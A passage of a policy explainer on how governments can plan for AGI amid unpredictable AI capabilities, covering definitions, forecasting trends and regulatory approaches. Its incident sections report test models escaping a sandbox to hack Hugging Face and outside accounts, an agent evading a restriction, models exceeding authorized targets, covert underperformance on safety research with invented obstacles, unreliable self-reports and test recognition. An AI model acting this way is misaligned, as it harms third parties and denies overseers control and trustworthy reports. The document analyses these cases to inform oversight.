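# How governments can plan for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence when developers cannot predict what their systems will do

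## What governments are planning for, and why the evidence comes late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though experts dispute the details of the definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are working toward both. Governments have started to plan for the consequences, but no one, including the developers, can reliably predict what the next system will be able to do.

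US law already requires some of this planning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess how adversaries might pursue it, draft policy for systems that "approach or achieve" it, and report by January 31, 2027. The section does not define AGI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that an earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks." Because Congress dropped that definition, the committee's members have to decide for themselves what counts as AGI.

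### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, splits this into two conditions: the system must be able to do many kinds of work, and it must do so without a person directing each step. Google DeepMind's definition refers instead to "most cognitive tasks." *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats this difference as political as well as technical, because each company's wording draws attention to a different basis for comparison.

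An AI could meet one of these definitions and fail the other. If desk jobs earned 45 percent of all wages in a country, an AI that could do every desk job there would meet the cognitive definition. It would fail the other if "most economically valuable work" means most work by value, because the remaining 55 percent of wages would go to jobs such as construction, nursing and cleaning.

A third definition compares AI with an individual person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Its test, adapted from those psychologists use on people, scores ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Those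 scores are old now, but the test's scope still matters for policy. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI," and they leave out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so a government would learn little from the test about how many jobs were about to disappear.

A government's plans can change considerably with its definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reports a survey in which AI researchers gave dates for two milestones. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. Someone who starts work at 25 in 2026 will be 46 at the first date and will have died well before the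 second, so a pensions ministry would plan quite differently depending on which milestone it used. The gap between the two answers matters more than the dates, which come from 2023 and deserve little weight today. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s and some leaders of frontier developers expected AGI within one to four years.

More capable systems have not settled the matter. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people would probably look back and place the creation of AGI at "about this time," according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, counted three different tests of AGI around the company: the charter's test of economic work, a profit threshold of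 at least $100 billion reportedly contained in its 2023 contract with Microsoft, and Brockman's personal judgment. The launch materials did not show that Astra met the charter's test. The headline evidence was a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The same model scored 62.7 percent under the puzzle-maker's standard conditions, which wipe the model's reasoning between moves.

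*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that disputes like this show that AGI is a contested concept, and that rival users of the term know this and exploit it, so further test results will not produce agreement. This seems right. A plan should therefore state its definition of AGI and name the person or body that decides whether a system meets it. The whole plan should not depend on that decision, because security measures that wait for it could start too late. While commentators argued about whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI rated it the first model to cross the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety framework, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself.

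Sarma and colleagues offer a way around the problem. They separate three events that the term AGI covers: a system shows a capability, organizations deploy it, and society changes as a result. These events may be years apart, so different parts of government can watch for different ones. Security agencies should respond to what systems can do, since an attacker needs only the capability. Labor ministries can wait for effects on employment and productivity.

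### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

The word "superintelligence" had a fairly stable meaning until September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording, and federal law covers the same range of technology as before.

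The terminology may change again. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, and that the draft has to address whether the new term should replace the old one in statute. For now, a planner who finds "Super Intelligence" in a US government document dated after September 2026 should read it as "AI" unless the text clearly means something narrower.

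### Three degrees of not knowing

Planners often use "risk" for everything that might go wrong. It helps to reserve the word for cases where the odds are known, because methods that work in those cases can mislead badly when the odds are unknown.

Risk, in the strict sense, means known odds. A car insurer cannot tell which customers will crash next year, but it can use decades of claims to predict the total quite closely. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have to estimate the odds by judgment. A health ministry ordering flu vaccine in the spring knows what mild and severe winters look like but has to guess which is coming. Deep uncertainty is worse because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are.

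What happens once AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems is a question of this last kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. More information does not reliably bring experts together, either. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers who trained alike and study identical data frequently disagree by a wide margin about timing and danger. Averaging their probabilities would produce a number, but it would hide the fact that they disagree about how the thing works. (Analysts have developed formal methods for choosing policies in this situation.)

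Not everything about AI is deeply uncertain. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and that investment figures show where informed people are putting their money. An energy ministry can use ordinary forecasting tools to predict data-center demand over the next few years, with ordinary error bars. It would be a mistake to apply the same error bars to predictions about the AI systems those data centers will produce.

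### Why the evidence arrives late

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge of the University of Aston, describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change its course but cannot foresee the effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could have steered the car's development with a few ordinances but had little reason to. By 1960 the reasons were obvious, but there were already suburbs that depended on cars.

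Collingridge recommended what he called intelligent trial and error, rather than forbidding whatever governments cannot foresee. This meant keeping technologies flexible and decisions decentralized, moving in steps small enough to reverse, finding mistakes quickly, and limiting their consequences.

In AI policy, the same problem is called the "evidence dilemma." The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) used the term, and Bengio and colleagues organized the second edition around it. AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage.

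Governments can go wrong by acting too early or by waiting too long. Suppose a legislature had decided a few years ago to judge how dangerous a model was purely by the computing power used in its initial training. Bengio and colleagues found that by 2025 a growing share of the improvement came afterward, from techniques that refine a trained model or let it compute for longer before answering. The rule would have missed much of the danger it was meant to catch. The risk of waiting is clearest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models after release, even if a dangerous ability turns up a month later.

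AI also makes Collingridge's dilemma harder. He had in mind a technology that matures while its effects become clear, but AI developers replace their models before that can happen. Sarma and colleagues count four developers that released major new models between November 17 and December 11, 2025, so by the time a careful study of a model appears, its users may well have moved to another. The safety report also goes out of date quickly. Its first edition needed two interim updates within the year, and the second, published in February 2026, covers evidence from before December 2025. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Astra, with its "Critical" rating, followed seven months later.

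A government that waits a year before acting may not know more at the end of it, either, although the case for patience assumes it will. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Performance in tests was already a poor guide to performance in the world, and developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Evidence of this kind will not simply accumulate while officials wait, which suggests starting with measures that produce it, such as incident reporting and independent testing. These measures cost little if the danger turns out to be small, and they make later, more expensive decisions better informed.

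### Anticipatory governance

Governments call the general response to this problem anticipatory governance, which means building foresight, information and adaptable rules into government before a technology's effects are known. The most widely endorsed version is the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. For a ministry, the framework's five elements amount to the following.

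- Guiding values: decide through open debate which public values are at stake and which take priority, before funding or regulating anything.
- Strategic intelligence: scan for early signs, assess the technology and its possible futures, and build up the capacity to keep doing so.
- Stakeholder engagement: consult companies, researchers and the public while their views can still change the outcome, without letting the loudest interests take over.
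- Agile regulation: review rules on a regular cycle, try them out under supervision, and regulate by results where evidence is thin.
- International cooperation: work with other governments on shared evidence, technical standards and norms.

Some of this already exists for AI. An OECD blog post, *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies that stand the test of time*, cites the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, as well as regulatory "sandboxes." In a sandbox, firms get temporary legal room to test new products while regulators watch and learn which rules need to change.

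The framework is a sound checklist, but it leaves most of the hard decisions open, perhaps unavoidably, because it is also meant to cover synthetic biology and quantum computing. It sets no thresholds and does not specify how often its "regular cycle" should repeat. Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. The fifth element also depends on other governments' willingness to take part. On September 23, 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios argued before the UN Security Council against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq. A ministry can still carry out the first four elements alone, and should probably have a version of its plan that assumes other governments will not take part.

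A government can turn the framework into a plan in roughly this order. It first finds out what developers know about their own systems and where that knowledge stops, then chooses a general approach: wait, forbid, prepare or build resilience. Next, it writes scenarios, each a coherent account of one plausible future, and compares how the candidate policies would fare in all of them. The comparison will reveal missing facts, many of which only the companies have, so the government needs ways to obtain them. It can then agree on triggers, the observable events that will set off a stated response, and prepare for the most difficult response, which is slowing development while rivals continue. Officials should rehearse an emergency before they face one. Finally, every task needs an owner with the legal power to carry it out, and the plan needs a fixed date for its revision.

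## What developers can and cannot foresee about their own systems

How far officials can trust a developer's predictions depends on what the developer is predicting. Developers can estimate quite accurately how well their next model will perform on average. They are much worse at predicting which abilities it will have, or how it will behave once people use it. No one can yet fully explain why a model behaves as it does. A developer may know no more than a good labor economist about how the model's use will affect society.

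### What follows a trend

Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Its average error falls smoothly as the developer adds computing power and data, so a company can train a few small models, measure their errors, and estimate the error of a far larger model before paying to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI published how this error had fallen over time and proposed using it to help pace AI development, according to the AI newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #196*.

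A model's average performance is predictable because it pools many small predictions, so gains on some make up for stalls on others. A particular ability isn't smoothed in this way. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time, it will finish the task about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step it finishes 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent 35 percent, and at 97 percent 74 percent. The steps improve gradually, but someone who tests only the whole task will see a model that can't do it, then a version or two later one that usually can.

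*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, describes this pattern. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8 percent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80 percent of the time. Developers still face this problem with newer systems. A developer could in principle foresee such a jump by tracking how often a model gets each step of a task right, but it would have to know beforehand which steps matter for an ability that perhaps no one has thought to test.

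Officials will often see a measure that is narrower than a broad average but covers more than a single ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and finds the model's "time horizon," the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the usual misreading, that a 12-hour horizon means the model can work alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of completing every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

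*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) cites METR for growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At that rate, the length doubles about every three months. However, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attaches the 4-minute figure to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Both dates could be right if little changed in the year between them, but counting from 2023 gives a doubling time of nearly five months. If the faster trend continued to February 2027, AI could complete tasks of about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work. The slower trend would give about 70 hours, less than two weeks.

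The measurements are also rough. Lee notes that METR's range for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR little to test it with. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent. By May it warned that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on the chart.

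In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, with a doubling time of four months on the original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance on work that calls for judgment lags behind. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

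Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies, and that this gap grew between June and October 2026. His objection is a good reason not to apply the METR chart to work such as benefits casework. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where success is often easy to check and an attacker can try again after a failure.

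Even a well-measured trend can change speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic's published estimate six weeks earlier had been "at least" 1.5. Planners who extrapolate from a trend should therefore also plan for progress at twice that rate.

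### Abilities that arrive ahead of schedule

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, for use in securing important software. Skeptics suspected that the claims about its hacking ability were marketing. To check, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw that someone has already found. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

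If a health ministry had used the trend line to set the date by which its hospitals needed to be able to patch their software within days, that date would have been about seven months too late.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also described the model as a step up in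 an area that was already moving fast.

The AI critic Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off trend on a broader index of AI capability. He means this to be reassuring, and it has some weight as an argument against imminent superintelligence. But it should worry a security agency more than reassure it, because an official who watched only the broad index would have missed the jump in the one ability that mattered to them.

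Epoch AI also reports that some of the early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. Because both versions had the same name, people who had read accurate test results still underestimated the one partners received.

Developers often learn what a model can do by testing it after building it. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra "may have" critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that the model did meet its "Critical" threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It launched Astra two days later. A government told of each step on the day it happened would have had 27 days between the first warning and the release.

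OpenAI's leaders have been fairly open about the difficulty. At the launch of Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "As the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had been taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off, and had gone outside it to look for the answers.

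*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 9 and ended on July 13. OpenAI reportedly did not know that its models were involved until after Hugging Face's announcement, and its staff first saw signs of the escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19. The company later confirmed that the models had also broken into accounts on outside services, four in all. If a law set the deadline for reporting an incident by when the developer became aware of it, the reporting period would not have started here until several days after the intrusion ended.

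Hugging Face was also surprised when it first tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the intrusion and their safety guardrails blocked much of the work. Presumably no one had designed the guardrails with this case in mind. The team switched to an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

One could argue that this was foreseeable, and that OpenAI committed ordinary negligence by running a dangerous test with weak containment. Anthropic made a similar argument about incidents involving its own models. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

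Anyone who tests a system's ability to break into computers should expect it to look for ways out of the test environment. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so 48 percent of the time when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. A behavior that appears in about half of trials is not hard to find, and nothing obvious would have prevented OpenAI from running such a test in June.

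But negligence explains only part of what happened. OpenAI could have foreseen that a model might get out, but which outside company it would target was much harder to foresee. OpenAI also had a second incident, after it had good reason to be careful. On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, staff had taken about nine days to see the first signs.

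OpenAI had become much faster at noticing problems, but its predictions had again failed and it was still slow to stop the run. The company's procedure expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. If that rule already applied on September 20, the run continued for well over an hour longer than the rule allowed.

The negligence argument gives governments a reason to act now. If the general type of accident is foreseeable, regulators can require containment, monitoring and a tested way to stop a run, even if no one can yet predict the details.

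### Behavior that tests miss or disagree about

OpenAI's new evaluation gave Astra a perfect result: it went beyond its authorized target in 0 percent of cases, against Sol's 48 percent. AISI ran its own simulated test of whether models would attack third parties outside the scope of their task, and the ranking came out the other way. Astra carried out a full simulated attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. An official who saw only OpenAI's figures would have picked Astra as the safer model. The rate fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not specifically listed was off limits, so some of the difference may come down to wording. That is not very comforting, because real users rarely write such careful instructions. (Models that recognize tests complicate all such results further.)

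Behavior can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the launch, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. The new version was better at finishing complex tasks, but it was also more likely to carry on without asking permission and less reliable in describing what it had done. Testing caught these problems before release, though OpenAI did not know their cause when it canceled the launch.

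In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra was oddly bad at helping with safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. Each pair used the same underlying code, but the names, comments and documentation presented the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The researchers scored the results against a checklist hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. Sol showed essentially no gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives the further breakdown:

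| Runs included in the comparison | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning contained a decision to hold back help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row is the most informative. The shortfall was associated with ethical doubt, even in runs where the model's reasoning contained no decision to do less. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half.

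This looks more like misplaced caution than a plot. Much safety research involves work that looks alarming, such as training a model to evade its monitors, and developers train their models to be wary of such requests. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or trying to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning. Marcus Williams of OpenAI also favors the milder explanation, in remarks collected by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The practical damage is the same either way, because a research team that gets poor work without being told may conclude that a safety method does not work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said a well-aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help.

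OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag most of these sessions, and the company found the problem because its staff were annoyed. It first noticed the behavior on August 20, two weeks before it launched Astra, and published its report on November 4, two months after the launch.

### Why a system behaves as it does

OpenAI had the model, its training data and its training history, but still could not establish the exact cause. The gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The researchers found two leads, but neither was conclusive. One automated grader used at that stage had scored covert underperformance relatively favorably in some tests. One set of training examples also looked suspicious, and the gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted that set's effect from the finished model.

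Developers cannot fully predict what a model will do because they write only the procedure that trains it. That procedure sets billions of numbers inside the model, and no one chooses them individually or knows what most of them do. People outside the field often find this hard to believe because they assume that someone wrote the model's software by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers produce the model's behavior.

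For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed for a full account of this kind, which would break a model into understandable parts and show how they work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a substantial shift away from that goal. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of specific unwanted behavior. One reason for the urgency is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading it will see less. Lindsey reports progress on translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

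Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Smith and his coauthors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Since two of the field's leading groups have given up the same ambition, governments should not plan on someone achieving it soon.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that neural networks look opaque mainly because researchers have used bad tools. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons (small processing units) in an early model, GPT-2 XL. With the help of modern AI, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda doubts that this would fully explain a model, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute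 to something harmful when combined with others. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Even if he is right about single neurons, officials would still need to know what the whole model will do.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before anyone understood the physics. This is a fair reply to the claim that society should never use what it cannot explain. But early boilers exploded, and in 1852 the US Congress responded by requiring pressure tests of steamboat boilers, without waiting for a finished theory of heat. Governments can do something similar with AI, but it will be harder than it was with boilers, where inspectors knew that the danger was too much pressure and could read it off a gauge.

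### What use of the system will do to society

Developers have the least advantage in predicting their systems' effects on society, because those effects depend on what millions of other people do with the product. The Government Office for Science describes two futures for 2030 with the same level of AI capability. In one, labor markets adapt and people move into new roles. In the other, companies push people out of most tasks and many lose their jobs. A labor ministry could not tell which to expect even if it knew exactly how capable the models would be.

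Prediction is also harder because deployment lags behind capability. When Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's scale, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, by the economics newsletter writer fasterplease, argued that the record would not by itself persuade American businesses to give up control.

Even inside a frontier developer, it is hard to predict overall progress from individual productivity. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was 1.9 times its earlier pace. The two figures measure different things, and people may overstate their productivity in informal polls. Still, a forecast of Anthropic's progress based on its employees' reports would have been far too high, and AI's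 effect on a national economy is much harder to predict.

Developers have data on who uses their systems and for what, and this data is more useful to an economics ministry than the developers' forecasts.

### What to ask a developer

Good answers to the questions below usually contain a date, a number or an admission of ignorance. "We don't know" can be a good answer if the developer also explains how it would find out.

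| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you predict this model would be able to do, and what did it turn out to do? | Written forecasts from before training, with ranges, including the ones that missed | A chart of rising scores drawn up afterward |
| Which version did you test, and how does it differ from the one you will release? | Results for the release version, with the tools that users will have | Results for an early version, and an assurance that little has changed |
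| Have outside testers reached a different result from yours? | Both figures, and the likely reason for the difference | Only the company's own figure |
| What unwanted behavior have your staff noticed for which you have not found the cause? | A dated list, including complaints from employees | "Our monitors have not flagged anything" |
| If a model left its test environment tonight, when would you know, and who could stop it? | Times measured in a drill or a real incident, and the name of the person on duty | "The environment is secure" |
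| Which of your safety claims depend on understanding the inside of the model? | The specific claims, and how often the method is wrong | "We understand how our models think" |
| How will this model affect employment? | Usage data by occupation, and an admission that the company cannot forecast the total | A confident number of jobs |

The first question becomes more useful each time an official asks it. Suppose a ministry collects a developer's forecasts of hacking ability for three successive models, and the models reach the predicted levels two, seven and three months early. The ministry still cannot tell how far off the fourth forecast will be, but it can show the treasury a reason to finish its defenses at least seven months before the date the developer gives.

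## Choosing a general approach: wait, forbid, prepare or build resilience

A government that asks developers all the right questions will still have to act with large gaps in its knowledge. Most people who have thought about this recommend one of four approaches. The government can rely on markets and existing law, and act once it can show that harm has occurred. It can forbid the most dangerous development until someone shows that it is safe. It can prepare to impose restrictions without imposing them yet. Or it can concentrate on helping society withstand whatever happens.

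A government that has not chosen an approach may still end up intervening, probably badly. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a month in which the Trump administration asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, and then fully rescinded them. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued.

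### Rely on markets and existing law

The best-known advocates of this approach in late 2026 are officials in the same administration. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that the Treasury secretary told a House committee on September 15 that the best safeguard is to hold AI companies responsible for what they build. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, said on October 12 that developers must test their products before release and tell the government about problems that arise. He cited existing product-liability law as one way to enforce this, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

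Liability gives developers a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. The expected cost to the developer is $5 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the danger. Officials don't need to know what the danger is or how to test for it, which is an advantage when developers understand their systems poorly and officials understand them even less.

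Rules that governments write in advance also have a poor record. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which favors a different approach, gives the example of a law on home audio recording that Congress passed in 1992. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) adds that "AI" may be the wrong thing to regulate, and that policymakers should first ask where a risk attaches. If criminals use cloned voices to trick banks, for example, a rule about how banks verify callers may do more good than a rule about AI models. Kupor also argues that there is "no magical kill switch", because if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on.

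Liability fails when the possible damage exceeds what the developer is worth. Suppose the damage could reach $5 trillion and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm to society is now $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore has reason to spend only about a tenth of what the danger warrants. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

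Legislators could fix some of this. Bullock (2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to combine compulsory insurance, punitive damages and strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if it was not careless. Insurers would have a reason to inspect a developer before covering it, though they would have no past claims on which to base their prices. However, these measures require changes to the law, so a government that relies on existing law would not benefit from them.

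Officials who take this position do more than wait. Kupor wants independent auditors to check companies' claims and the government to be able to verify compliance. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent took a more active role after banks warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Bessent then helped shape the June executive order on voluntary review of advanced models. He acted before advanced models had caused an outage in these systems, so even he does not seem to think that governments should always wait for demonstrated harm.

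The order still followed the market-led approach in one important respect. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release, and that the final version cut the government's early access to models from up to 90 days to 30.

By October Bessent was criticizing "alarmism without solutions" from AI leaders. When an interviewer mentioned that executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). That is a fair challenge to any company that believes its own warnings, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the administration's 308-word voluntary safety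 pact "no substitute for hard law," according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

The administration may not hold this position for long. Bessent himself has acknowledged a need to "prepare for every occasion" (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet as fiercely divided, and the task force has to reconcile its factions. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities (Bloomberg, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*).

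### Forbid until someone shows that it is safe

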